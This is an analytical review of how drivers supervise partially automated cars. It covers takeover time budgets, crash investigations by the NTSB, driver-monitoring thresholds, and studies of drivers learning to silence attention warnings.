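The interval from the takeover request to the moment when the car reaches its limit is called the time budget. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to see how long it should be. They define it as

$$\text{time budget} = \text{takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

where the buffer is the time left for the manoeuvre itself after the driver has started to act.

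The buffer determines how hard the driver must brake. Suppose a car travelling at speed $v$ keeps that speed until the driver brakes, and has to stop before an obstacle. If $B$ is the time budget and $T$ the takeover time, the car is still $v(B-T)$ from the obstacle when braking starts, and the steady deceleration it needs is

$$a = \frac{v}{2(B-T)}$$

At 120 km/h, this gives the following figures in m/s². An emergency stop on a dry road reaches roughly 8 or 9.

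| Takeover time | 5 s warning | 7 s warning | 10 s warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 s | 8.3 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 4 s | 16.7 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 6 s | too late | 16.7 | 4.2 |

Using a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the time a driver needs to take back control, which could turn a hard stop into a crash with five seconds' warning but makes little difference with ten. In an experiment by Melcher and others, listed in the review, drivers had ten seconds' warning and took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5. With seven seconds' warning, a driver as slow as the slowest of them would have had 0.3 seconds left.

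Liang and colleagues found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds for how long drivers should be given to take over. From these and the takeover times behind them, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The driver's reaction, which gets most of the attention, would then account for less than a third of the time a takeover needs. These averages are only a rough guide, because the studies tested different speeds and judged success differently. Some looked for the fewest collisions. Others asked drivers what felt comfortable, and in one of these, elderly drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

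Liang and colleagues report that very early requests to take over bring no further gain in safety, and that drivers may take them for false alarms and ignore them. They propose that cars predict how long the particular driver will need and set the time budget to match. The car would also have to allow generously for error, because a prediction that is right on average would still give too little time to some of the slow drivers it is meant to protect. The range of the car's sensors also limits the time budget. A car that first detects an obstacle four seconds away can't give seven seconds' warning.

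Real takeovers may also be quicker than simulated ones. The review cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. But the people in those cars may well have been watching the road, in which case their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone using a tablet would take over.

### Failures without a warning

All of this assumes that the car detects the problem and alerts the driver. In a silent failure, the automation misses something and carries on without sounding the tone that got distracted drivers to look up in under a second. A driver who is reading won't notice the problem until they next look at the road.

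In the meta-analysis, people took over only 0.58 seconds faster with a takeover request than without one. That figure almost certainly understates how much a warning helps a distracted driver, because an average takeover time leaves out anyone who never took over.

In an early simulator experiment, twenty people rode in a car on an automated highway, a system then under discussion in which cars would control their own speed and follow one another closely. When another car merged in front, the automation did not detect it, and the driver had to take over the speed control to keep the gap from shrinking to about ten centimetres. Half of the drivers did not take over. *Reply to Comments on `Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation'* (De Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues, 1999) responds to comments on this experiment, including on whether a simulator is suitable for studying such reactions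 and whether drivers can reclaim control when the automation has missed something.

The doubt about simulators is fair, since nobody gets hurt in one. The drivers were also new to a system built to follow very closely, so some may have thought the shrinking gap was normal. Still, the experiment shows that when a system fails without an alarm, a danger straight ahead may not be enough to make a person intervene. The researchers varied how closely the cars followed one another, not whether the driver had something else to do, so the experiment can't tell us whether a secondary task makes such failures worse.

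### Takeovers on real roads

Silent takeovers are routine at Level 2, where drivers often step in because they don't like what the car is doing. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 short recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers. The car's factory system was driving in about two-thirds of them, and openpilot, an add-on system, was driving in the rest. They excluded takeovers made only to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206.

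In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began to do so before the automation switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second. This is mostly because pressing the brake turns many of these systems off.

The danger often increased after the automation switched off. A common measure of danger is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. An experiment that treated the driver's first action as the end of the takeover would have recorded these takeovers as complete while the danger was still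 growing.

This doesn't mean the drivers responded badly. Suppose a car is 60 metres behind a stationary lorry and closing at 20 m/s, so the time to collision is three seconds. With a gap $s$ and a closing speed $c$, the driver avoids a crash by braking steadily at more than $c^2/2s$, or 3.3 m/s². But the time to collision starts to rise only when the braking exceeds $c^2/s$, or 6.7 m/s². If the driver brakes at 5 m/s², the time to collision falls at first, even though the car stops 20 metres short of the lorry.

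Wang and Zhou also studied what prompts drivers to take over. They modeled how people brake after taking over, then used the model to estimate how a person would have driven just before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing the gap ahead faster, relative to its size, than the model predicted a person would. Including this difference improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, but it fits the common-sense idea that supervisors intervene when the car brakes later than they would.

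If so, looking away is especially harmful for silent failures. The driver has to notice, over a second or two, that the car isn't braking, and a driver who looks up halfway through has missed the part that would have shown the car was late. The recordings can't test this because they contain no video of the driver, so they don't show who was on a phone. They also contain only takeovers, so they leave out any driver who missed a hazard altogether and was lucky enough not to crash.

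The recordings do show that silent failures like the one in the Houston crash are not isolated events. The researchers reviewed 749 takeovers because they looked dangerous, and 97 of these seemed to involve a vehicle ahead that was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's own data. Wang and Zhou caution that this doesn't identify the fault, and some of the mismatch could come from the recording.

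### Watching the hazard and still hitting it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) came very close to testing whether a supervisor who puts the phone away, watches the road and holds the wheel will be fine, as the evidence so far might suggest. On a test track, people supervised a car whose automation was very reliable. After half an hour, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond to it.

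Reminders from the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mistaken expectation: these drivers could see the object but did not understand in time that they, not the car, had to deal with it. Inattentional blindness does not seem to have been the cause. In signal detection terms, the drivers were too reluctant to act.

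Supervising could produce this reluctance even in someone who is paying full attention. A person driving by hand who sees a stopped car just brakes. A supervisor also has to decide that the automation isn't about to brake, and the surest way to find out is to wait, which seems more reasonable the better the automation has performed. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and the automation would normally start braking gently, at 3 m/s², 185 metres from a stopped car. A supervisor who waits one second past that point, and takes another second to act, has to brake at 4.7 m/s². One who waits two seconds needs 6.5 m/s², and one who waits three needs 10.7 m/s², which is more than the tyres can deliver.

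A test track may exaggerate the effect. People know the researchers are unlikely to let them get hurt, and a driver might reasonably choose to run over a bag. So the 28% is a poor estimate of how often attentive drivers would crash on a real road.

The result changes the argument about secondary tasks without refuting it. Its first premise made attention necessary for catching a failure, and these drivers show that it isn't sufficient. Let $q$ be the chance that a driver is attending to the hazard in time, and $r$ the chance that a driver who is attending acts in time. The chance of catching the failure is then

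$$P = q \times r$$

Suppose $r$ is 0.72, as on the test track, and a phone reduces $q$ from 0.95 to 0.60. The driver then catches 43% of failures with the phone and 68% without it. Removing the phone helps a lot but still leaves almost a third of failures uncaught, and even perfect attention would catch only 72%. Raising $r$ requires something other than attention, such as experience of having to intervene, or automation whose limits are obvious at the time. The calculation assumes that a secondary task has no effect on $r$, although someone who has just looked up from a message may be more inclined than usual to let the car handle the situation.

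### What Level 3 does instead

Level 2 driving systems are meant to prevent secondary tasks by alerting drivers when their attention wanders. Level 3 systems permit these tasks, but are designed to warn drivers of failures early enough for them to take over.

The main international rule is UN Regulation No. 157, which came into force in 2021 for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways. It originally applied only at speeds up to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Mercedes-Benz began selling one such system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in 2022.

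Under the regulation, the car must ask the driver to take over and must keep driving while it waits. If the driver does not respond, the car begins to stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It may begin to stop at once if it has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself instead of relying on a driver who isn't looking.

Ten seconds is longer than nearly all the average takeover times in the meta-analysis, and a little longer than the 8.65-second total of Liang and colleagues' averages. It won't be enough for everyone. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds on average, although they had no reason to hurry. If drivers do nothing, the car stops, which protects the slowest ones. In the simulator with the tablets, a driver who did nothing would drive into the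 crash, so those experiments overstate the risk of a slow response in a car that follows the regulation. Stopping on a motorway is still dangerous, but much less so than hitting an obstacle at full speed.

The regulation also limits what the driver may be doing. The car has to check that the driver is in the seat and available to respond, which rules out sleeping. Anything the driver is watching on the car's own screen must switch off when the takeover request comes, which removes the distraction when it would do most harm and leaves the driver's hands free. This does not affect a phone or tablet that the driver has brought along, which the meta-analysis suggests drivers are slower to give up.

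A warning period helps only with failures that the car detects. If a Level 3 car misses a merging vehicle, as the automated highway system did, it won't ask the driver to take over, and the driver may be watching a film, as Level 3 allows. A Level 2 driver might at least be looking at the road. Allowing secondary tasks is therefore safe only if the car almost never has such undetected failures, which doesn't depend on how quickly the driver reacts.

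## Fatal crashes in which the supervising driver was attending to something else

Crash investigators work backwards from a failure that somebody missed, whereas experimenters choose the failure and watch what the supervisor does. Newer cars sometimes record where the driver was looking. The NTSB obtained such records for the Houston driver, who hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, and for another Ford driver who crashed in Philadelphia eight days later. Both cars were in hands-free mode.

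### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of a motorway with a 70 mph limit. A camera facing the driver recorded the direction of his gaze every 0.2 seconds, so the durations below are approximate.

| Time before impact | Where he looked | Duration | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Centre screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
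| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Centre screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Centre screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

The car covered about 134 metres during the four seconds he spent looking at the screen. (One passage in the NTSB report puts his time looking at the road at no more than 0.4 seconds, but the full list adds up to one second.)

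Each of his three glances at the screen lasted less than two seconds, the limit for glances away from the road that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the US, recommends to designers of in-car devices. But he looked back at the road too briefly, like the driver in the earlier example who missed every hazard.

Whether 0.4 seconds is long enough to recognise a stopped car depends partly on whether a driver expects one. The NTSB cites laboratory work by Wolfe and others in which people could usually spot a sudden hazard in less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one. When Kosovicheva and others put hazards in only 1% of clips, people missed 57% of the hazards. A stopped car in the distance may be even harder to recognise, because a driver has to notice that its image is growing. The Honda's image would have grown by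 about an eighth during the driver's first look at the road in those five seconds. It would have grown by a third during his next look, but by then he was about 50 metres away.

If he needed 1.5 seconds to react and could then brake at 8 m/s², stopping from 74.7 mph would have taken about 120 metres, a distance he was covering every 3.6 seconds. He looked up when he was almost exactly that far from the Honda, so he could have stopped in time only if he had recognised it immediately. Braking later would still have made the impact less severe, and he might have had time to steer round the Honda.

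He'd had better chances earlier. The Honda was in clear view under street lights for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds of driving. A driver further ahead had seen it and moved over, faster than usual but without jerking the wheel. His car had warned him to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. Including the final four seconds, he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds. The NTSB places all of this within the last 30 seconds, but he must have looked away before then to set off the first warning, so the period was probably closer to 35 seconds.

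The car gave no warning in the last five seconds because its timer allowed the driver to look away for five continuous seconds and restarted whenever the camera detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every five without triggering a warning. The system rated this driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. European safety ratings already require cars to add up repeated short glances.

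The driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed it, since someone who looks up three times in five seconds could easily feel that he is watching the road. He was probably awake, because his eyes were moving between the screen and the road. A photograph taken by the camera two seconds before impact shows one eye apparently closed and the other partly open, but the NTSB found no other evidence of fatigue.

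### Overreliance, and what Ford expected of the car

The NTSB concluded that the navigation screen had probably distracted the driver, and that this distraction stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The gaze record is good evidence of distraction, but the evidence for overreliance is more indirect. The investigators inferred it from his brief looks at the road, the earlier warnings and signs that he understood the system. Most of this evidence is the behaviour that overreliance is supposed to explain, which is the kind of problem Dekker and Hollnagel describe. People driving by hand also look at maps for too long, and nobody recorded how this driver used the screen when he was steering.

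The car's automatic emergency braking did not work either. This system is separate from cruise control and is meant to brake hard when a crash is close. According to Ford's manual, it worked up to the car's top speed, but less well in some conditions, including at night. After the crash, Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems combining radar and a camera to detect a stationary vehicle with enough certainty to brake for it at night and at motorway speed. Ford also said that its handling of false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry.

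Ford may be right about the technology of the time, but that makes it harder to justify giving a driver the job of supervising it. The cruise control would not brake for the Honda at that speed, and the emergency braking could not be relied on to detect it in the dark, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver.

From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to have emergency braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night, and at least activates at speeds up to about 90 mph. The NTSB estimates that if the Ford had started braking at the distance a car needs to stop from 62 mph, it would have hit the Honda at about 39 mph instead of 74. In one study of rear-end crashes, the chance of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher speed and less than 1% at the lower. The rule does not guarantee this result, because it sets no minimum reduction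 in speed for cars travelling above 62 mph.

### Alcohol, speed, a phone and automation in Philadelphia

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford driven by a 23-year-old woman hit a stationary Hyundai at 72 mph in roadworks on Interstate 95. The Hyundai's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota in front, and the crash killed them both. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver failed to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distracted, probably by a phone. It attributed the distraction to her overreliance on the car's automation and misuse of it, and listed her speed as a contributing factor. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others.

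The NTSB estimated from a hospital test three and a half hours after the crash that her blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver to be impaired. Her cannabis result is much weaker evidence of impairment, because nobody recorded when the blood sample was taken and frequent users can have similar levels long after the effects wear off.

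Her speed is also certain, and its effect is easier to calculate. The speed limit was 45 mph, and the road gave a clear view of the Hyundai from about 160 metres. With the same reaction time and braking as before, a driver doing 71 mph would need about 111 metres to stop, which leaves about 1.5 seconds to notice the car. At 45 mph, the driver would need about 56 metres, which leaves over five seconds. Both times may be overestimates, because a car ahead of her may have blocked her view until it swerved round the stopped vehicles.

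The automation helped her to speed. Ford offered a version of cruise control that follows the speed limit, but drivers could use hands-free mode without it. Even with this version on, drivers could set the car to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, so the car might still have done 65 mph through the roadworks, where the limit was 45 mph.

The driver was probably using her phone, but this is not proven. The camera's only photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object. Her phone records show no call or text at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone itself to see whether she was using an app. The car recorded her as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds. However, when the NTSB tested the same model, it found that the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object in their line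 of sight. The camera could therefore have missed phone use, but it is also possible that she was staring at the road, too drunk to react.

Overreliance has the weakest support. The NTSB inferred it mainly from the driver's probable phone use and from a warning she received 26 seconds before the crash for looking away. It never interviewed her and could not establish how well she knew the system.

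Nobody can divide the blame between these causes in percentages, because more than one may have been enough to cause the crash. A sober driver watching the road at 71 mph might still have hit the Hyundai if the swerving car revealed it late. A driver as drunk as she was might have hit it at 45 mph, with or without a phone, although the car's emergency braking would have been more likely to help at that speed. It is also unclear what she would have done in a car without automation, but if she had driven home by hand, she would still have been a danger to other people.

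This makes the Philadelphia crash much weaker evidence about secondary tasks than the San Antonio crash. Oddly, NTSB (2026) emphasised overreliance on automation in the news release announcing its findings on both crashes, and did not mention the Philadelphia driver's drinking.

### Mountain View and Tempe

In March 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a motorway barrier, killing the driver. The NTSB cites the crash as a clear case of deliberate misuse because he had been playing a game on his phone.

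The Ford in San Antonio failed to brake, while the Tesla steered out of its lane. A driver might notice a car leaving its lane more easily than one failing to brake, because there is movement to see and perhaps to feel, but only if the driver is watching the road or has hands on the wheel.

In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving car that Uber was testing hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The employee supervising the car from the driver's seat had been watching a video on her phone. Uber had earlier reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

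Unlike an ordinary commuter, she was paid to watch the car and had no reason to think it was a finished product. Thackray and Touchstone's students took their role as a backup seriously for two hours, but a test operator has to do so shift after shift, mostly with nothing to correct. Her case shows that being paid to supervise and knowing that the automation is unfinished don't always keep an operator watching, though one case can't show how often paid operators stop.

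Uber had removed the second operator, the only other person in the car who could have noticed that the driver was looking at a phone. A second operator might also have seen the pedestrian. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the crash, since two people can each rely on the other to watch. In its investigation of the Tempe crash, the NTSB also faulted Uber for poor oversight of its operators.

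In three of these four crashes, the people who died were outside the automated car. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries.

All four cases also involved a visual task, which fits the evidence that such tasks do the most harm. But investigators are also more likely to detect visual tasks, because a video or game can leave a record on a phone and a camera can show a driver looking at a screen. Being lost in thought leaves no such evidence, so crash reports probably understate how often people miss failures while their eyes are on the road.

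### Why crash reports can't give the risk

The NTSB had found inattention or distraction among the probable causes of every earlier Level 2 crash it investigated. This is limited evidence that secondary tasks are dangerous, because the NTSB investigates only a few crashes, usually fatal ones or ones that raise a wider safety question. Its reports leave out drivers who looked away and got home safely.

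Even a complete list of crashes would not be enough. Suppose drivers were looking away in a share $p_c$ of crashes, and look away for a share $p_e$ of all the time they spend supervising. The crash rate while looking away, relative to the rate while watching, is

$$R = \frac{p_c/(1-p_c)}{p_e/(1-p_e)}$$

If drivers were looking away in 80% of crashes but for only 20% of their driving time, a crash would be 16 times as likely while they were looking away as while they were watching the road. With the same share of crashes, the ratio would be 4 if they looked away half the time and 1 if they looked away 80% of the time. Crash investigations provide some information about how often drivers were looking away when they crashed, but none about how often they look away in general. Even a high ratio could partly reflect other factors such as alcohol, since drunk drivers may also use their phones more.

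In some earlier cases, the NTSB inferred that the driver was disengaged because the driver did not respond to an obvious hazard in time. But the test-track experiment by Victor and others showed that drivers can also fail to respond to an object they are watching, so a missing response doesn't prove that the driver was attending to something else. The San Antonio case is more persuasive because investigators had a record of where the driver looked.

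### Who reports crashes

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. These include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an airbag or leave a car needing a tow. Tesla filed 2,439 reports up to December 2025, about 85% of the total. No other carmaker filed more than 99. Ford filed 35, and nine carmakers filed fewer than ten.

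Tesla's 85% share of reported crashes is not a reliable measure of its share of all such crashes. In a study of nine other large carmakers, 54% of their 2023 models could steer themselves to stay centred in a lane, so other companies also have many such cars on the road. The NTSB thinks that much of the gap in reported crashes comes from how companies find out about them. Tesla learned of 83% of the crashes it reported through data that its cars sent wirelessly. Ford's cars also send data, but Ford did not design its data programs to detect reportable crashes, and the programs do not transmit whether an airbag went off.

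Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver wrote about it on an online forum that Ford staff monitored. It learned about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. Since Ford went weeks without knowing about two fatal crashes, it has probably missed less serious ones.

Suppose one company's cars have 100 reportable crashes and it detects 80% of them, while another's have 200 and it detects 4%. The company with fewer crashes files 80 reports and the other files eight. A fair comparison requires knowing how often each company misses a crash, and also how far people drove with the automation on and on what kinds of road. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make companies report that mileage. The NTSB closed the request in 2026, judging NHTSA's action unacceptable.

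Investigators also depend on whatever a carmaker chooses to record. In the San Antonio car, the module that should have saved data from the sensors stored nothing about the crash. In the Philadelphia car, the module saved only the last two seconds before impact, too little to show when the car ahead had swerved. US rules do not require cars to record whether Level 2 automation was on, and in 2025 NHTSA dropped a plan that might have led to such a requirement.

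### Whether automation changes crash rates

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by comparing cars that have partial automation with similar cars that don't. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, have found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The NTSB describes a 2024 IIHS study in which Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After allowing for other differences, including headlights and visibility, she did not find a lower crash rate in the Level 2 cars. She concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience.

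That does not show that partial automation is dangerous. An effect in either direction is also hard to detect this way, because the comparison covers all the driving those cars do, including the many journeys with the automation off. Suppose 10% of their crashes would normally happen where and when people use the automation. If automation halved those crashes, the total would fall by only 5%, and if it doubled them, the total would rise by 10%, and a study could easily miss either change.

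The lack of a clear benefit could also come from two effects that cancel out and that crash totals can't separate. A car that steadily keeps its lane and following distance may prevent some crashes that people would have caused when driving manually, while drivers who look away because the car is doing this may cause others.

The cars in Cicchino's study also date from 2013 to 2019, and none was a Ford. Newer hands-free systems may do better, because they handle more of the driving and monitor the driver's eyes, or worse, because they require even less of the driver. The two Ford crashes don't establish which, but they show that a system that monitors the driver's eyes can still fail to detect that nobody is supervising it.

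## Ways to keep a supervising driver attentive, and what they achieve

Drivers of partially automated cars are already told to watch the road, but the NTSB thinks such instructions have limited effect. Other remedies target the reasons a secondary task makes supervision worse. People neglect reliable automation partly because nothing happens when they do, so driver monitoring systems respond to inattention, usually with a warning. Training and periods of manual control are meant to keep drivers expecting failures. Some designs reduce or eliminate what the driver has to supervise.

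### Steering sensors and cameras

No car can measure attention directly, so carmakers measure something that usually goes with it. Many Level 2 cars once relied entirely on torque, the turning force a driver's hands put on the steering wheel. Newer ones often add a camera that tracks the driver's eyes and head.

Torque sensing may falsely warn a driver who is resting a hand lightly on the wheel, but it doesn't warn one who nudges the wheel with a knee and keeps reading. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. According to the NTSB, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip, and the sensor detected torque for a total of 25 seconds of that time.

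When the automation fails without warning, a camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a more relevant check than one for hands on the wheel, because the driver has to see a stopped car before they can steer away from it or brake. But the camera only records where the eyes point, which doesn't show whether the driver is thinking about the road. It can also record a driver as watching the road when they are looking at a phone in their line of sight, as the Ford's camera did in the NTSB's tests after the Philadelphia crash.

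Drivers can defeat a camera too. Shepardson (2026), in *Claims Journal*, reports that Representative Krishnamoorthi asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards when something blocks the cabin camera, or when drivers use sunglasses or hats to interfere with it. Carmakers could treat drivers as inattentive whenever the camera can't read their faces, but then a driver wearing sunglasses on a bright day would get warnings even while watching the road.

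### How long a look is too long

Europe's best-known thresholds come from the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety. The rating is voluntary, but a car needs eye tracking to get top marks, according to the European Transport Safety Council's article *Euro NCAP* (2026). The table compares the Fords in the two fatal crashes with version 1.1 of Euro NCAP's requirements, from October 2025, as the NTSB describes them. Euro NCAP's current *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) is version 1.2, from July.

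| | Ford's system | Euro NCAP, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 s | After 3 s |
| Warning for repeated short looks away | None | After 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the steering wheel | Not detected | Car must detect it |

The rule for when a distraction ends matters as much as the limits. Euro NCAP's *DSM spot testing guidance* treats repeated short looks away from the road as one continuing distraction until the driver has watched the road long enough to assess the situation fully. By that definition, the San Antonio driver was distracted throughout the last five seconds before the crash, because he never looked at the road for longer than 0.4 seconds.

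The NTSB estimated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, well over Euro NCAP's limit of ten. Even so, a warning at that limit might not have come in time. The car recorded his gaze only for the last five seconds, so nobody knows whether he took a two-second look at the road before then, which would have restarted the count. If he didn't, the count would have reached ten at least eight seconds before impact. If he did so after the car's last warning, it would have reached only four by the time he hit the Honda.

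The three-second limit would more certainly have changed what happened. His last warning came eight seconds before impact, after he had looked away for either five or eight seconds. With a three-second limit, it would have come 10 or 13 seconds before impact. But the actual warning came about 270 metres from the Honda, more than twice the distance he needed to stop, so an earlier one would have helped only if he had responded with a longer look. A system that requires a two-second look is more likely to get that response.

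Drivers could also keep within these thresholds and still supervise badly. Suppose a driver looks away for 2.9 seconds, back for two, and so on, and each look back resets both counts. The driver never gets a warning but has their eyes off the road 59% of the time. Under the assumptions of the earlier glance example, where a hazard must be noticed within three seconds and takes one second to recognise, this driver misses

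$$p = \frac{2.9 + 2 - 3}{2.9 + 2} \approx 39\%$$

of hazards. If Euro NCAP counted all the time away in every 30 seconds, whether or not the driver had looked back for two seconds, the same driver could take only three such glances in that time and would miss about 19%.

Lower limits mean more warnings. *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026), from Seeing Machines, a company that sells driver monitoring technology, reports that people in ordinary driving looked away long enough to count as a long distraction about once every 1.1 hours. They built up enough short looks away to reach the limit about once every 4.8 hours. At those rates, someone who drives 500 hours a year would get roughly 560 warnings a year. If the automation left the driver only one hazard to handle every 10,000 hours, there would be about 11,000 warnings for each hazard.

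These warnings would be right that the driver was looking away, but almost none would come when there was any danger to see, so drivers could easily come to regard them as a nuisance. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) allows for this by having assessors also try each car on the road, where they may withhold points for monitoring that drivers find seriously unacceptable. This check is sensible, but it gives carmakers a reason to make warnings less annoying, and an effective warning will annoy a driver who wants to read messages.

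One way to reduce the conflict is to warn the driver sooner when the road is more demanding. The NTSB notes that Ford's system did not do this in the Philadelphia roadworks, where lanes were narrow and there was little shoulder. It could have warned sooner there and later on open roads, although the San Antonio crash happened on a road that looked easy.

### Fourteen new Tesla drivers

The most detailed study of how drivers respond to these warnings over time is *Finding windows of opportunity*, by Mueller, Gershon and colleagues at IIHS and MIT (2024). Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. The car had a cabin camera, but at the time Autopilot used only steering-wheel torque to monitor the driver's attention.

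When the sensor detected too little torque, the warnings escalated as follows:

1. An icon and a message appeared on the central screen, with a flashing blue light and no sound.
2. After up to about 15 seconds, the icon turned red and the car sounded a tone, then two.
3. If the driver still did not respond, the car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

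Drivers could stop the sequence by turning the steering wheel slightly or moving a scroll wheel on it. They triggered it 3,858 times in 12,161 miles, about once every three miles, and stopped it at the silent stage 98% of the time.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stayed silent, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
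| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

Silent reminders became 26% more frequent and escalations 64% less frequent. The drop in escalations is less certain because it is based on only 38 events in the first week and nine in the last, and one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16 lockouts.

The bottom row of the table suggests that drivers were not becoming more attentive, though a carmaker that looked only at escalations might conclude that they were. In the first week, most reminders were false alarms by the system's own standard, since the driver was touching the wheel but not turning it enough. By the fourth week, most began with both hands off. Applying those percentages to the silent reminders gives about 52 hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 189 in the fourth. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner after a reminder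 ended.

Drivers can watch the road without holding the wheel, so the researchers also measured what drivers did from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it. Around silent reminders, the share of time drivers spent on activities unrelated to driving rose by 9 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. The share they spent looking away from both the road and the central screen also rose by 9 points.

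Despite that second rise, the time drivers spent looking at the road can hardly have changed, because glances at the central screen fell by 8 points over the same period. Looking at the lap instead of the screen may still matter, since the screen shows the car's speed and whether Autopilot is on. The study also doesn't report how attention changed during the rest of each trip, when there were no reminders.

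The reminder itself drew drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road for 77% of the time before a silent reminder and 56% during it, while glances at the central screen rose from 12% to 32%. The message appeared where drivers could not read it and watch the road at the same time. A sound or a vibration would not require them to look away, which is one reason to use it from the start.

### When the measure replaces the thing measured

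Steering-wheel torque was a reasonable proxy for attention before drivers knew about it, since someone holding the wheel and correcting the car's path is usually watching the road. Once drivers know that torque silences the warnings, they have a reason to nudge the wheel, which is much easier than paying continuous attention. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, blamed the problem on drivers learning that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds".

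A proxy for attention is more useful the harder it is to produce without attention. A driver can satisfy a torque sensor in under a second without looking up, but the easiest way to satisfy a camera that requires two seconds of gaze at the road is to look at the road for two seconds. The driver may still be thinking about a message, but a stopped car would at least be in view. This is a better argument for cameras than their accuracy, but it depends on how long the driver must look to reset the system. Ford's system reset after 0.2 seconds, so a brief glance satisfied it much as a nudge of the wheel satisfied the Tesla.

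The Tesla study shows that warnings with consequences change how drivers behave. Within weeks, drivers learned to avoid escalations, and Mueller and colleagues think the threat of a lockout deters persistent misuse. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change could reflect people getting used to a new car. But if drivers can learn a sequence of reminders that quickly, they might learn a better habit from a system that rewarded long looks at the road.

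Even a perfect gaze monitor would miss some failures, since some of the test-track drivers hit an object they were looking at. Monitoring can make drivers more likely to look in time, but it probably does little to make them act once they are looking.

### Giving the job back for ten minutes

Returning control to people now and then might help with both, because it reminds them what failures look like and that they can handle them. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a three-task flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiments.

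The experiment ran for three half-hour sessions. During the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the automation's failures. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. In another group, people took them over only if they had been monitoring badly. The comparison groups had automated gauges throughout. When the automation resumed, both groups with manual control caught significantly more of its failures than before.

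This is one of the more encouraging results in the complacency research, because people still had their two other tasks. The ten minutes may have worked by getting people to include the gauges in their regular checks again. People may also have learned how often malfunctions occur, which the automation normally hid by correcting most of them.

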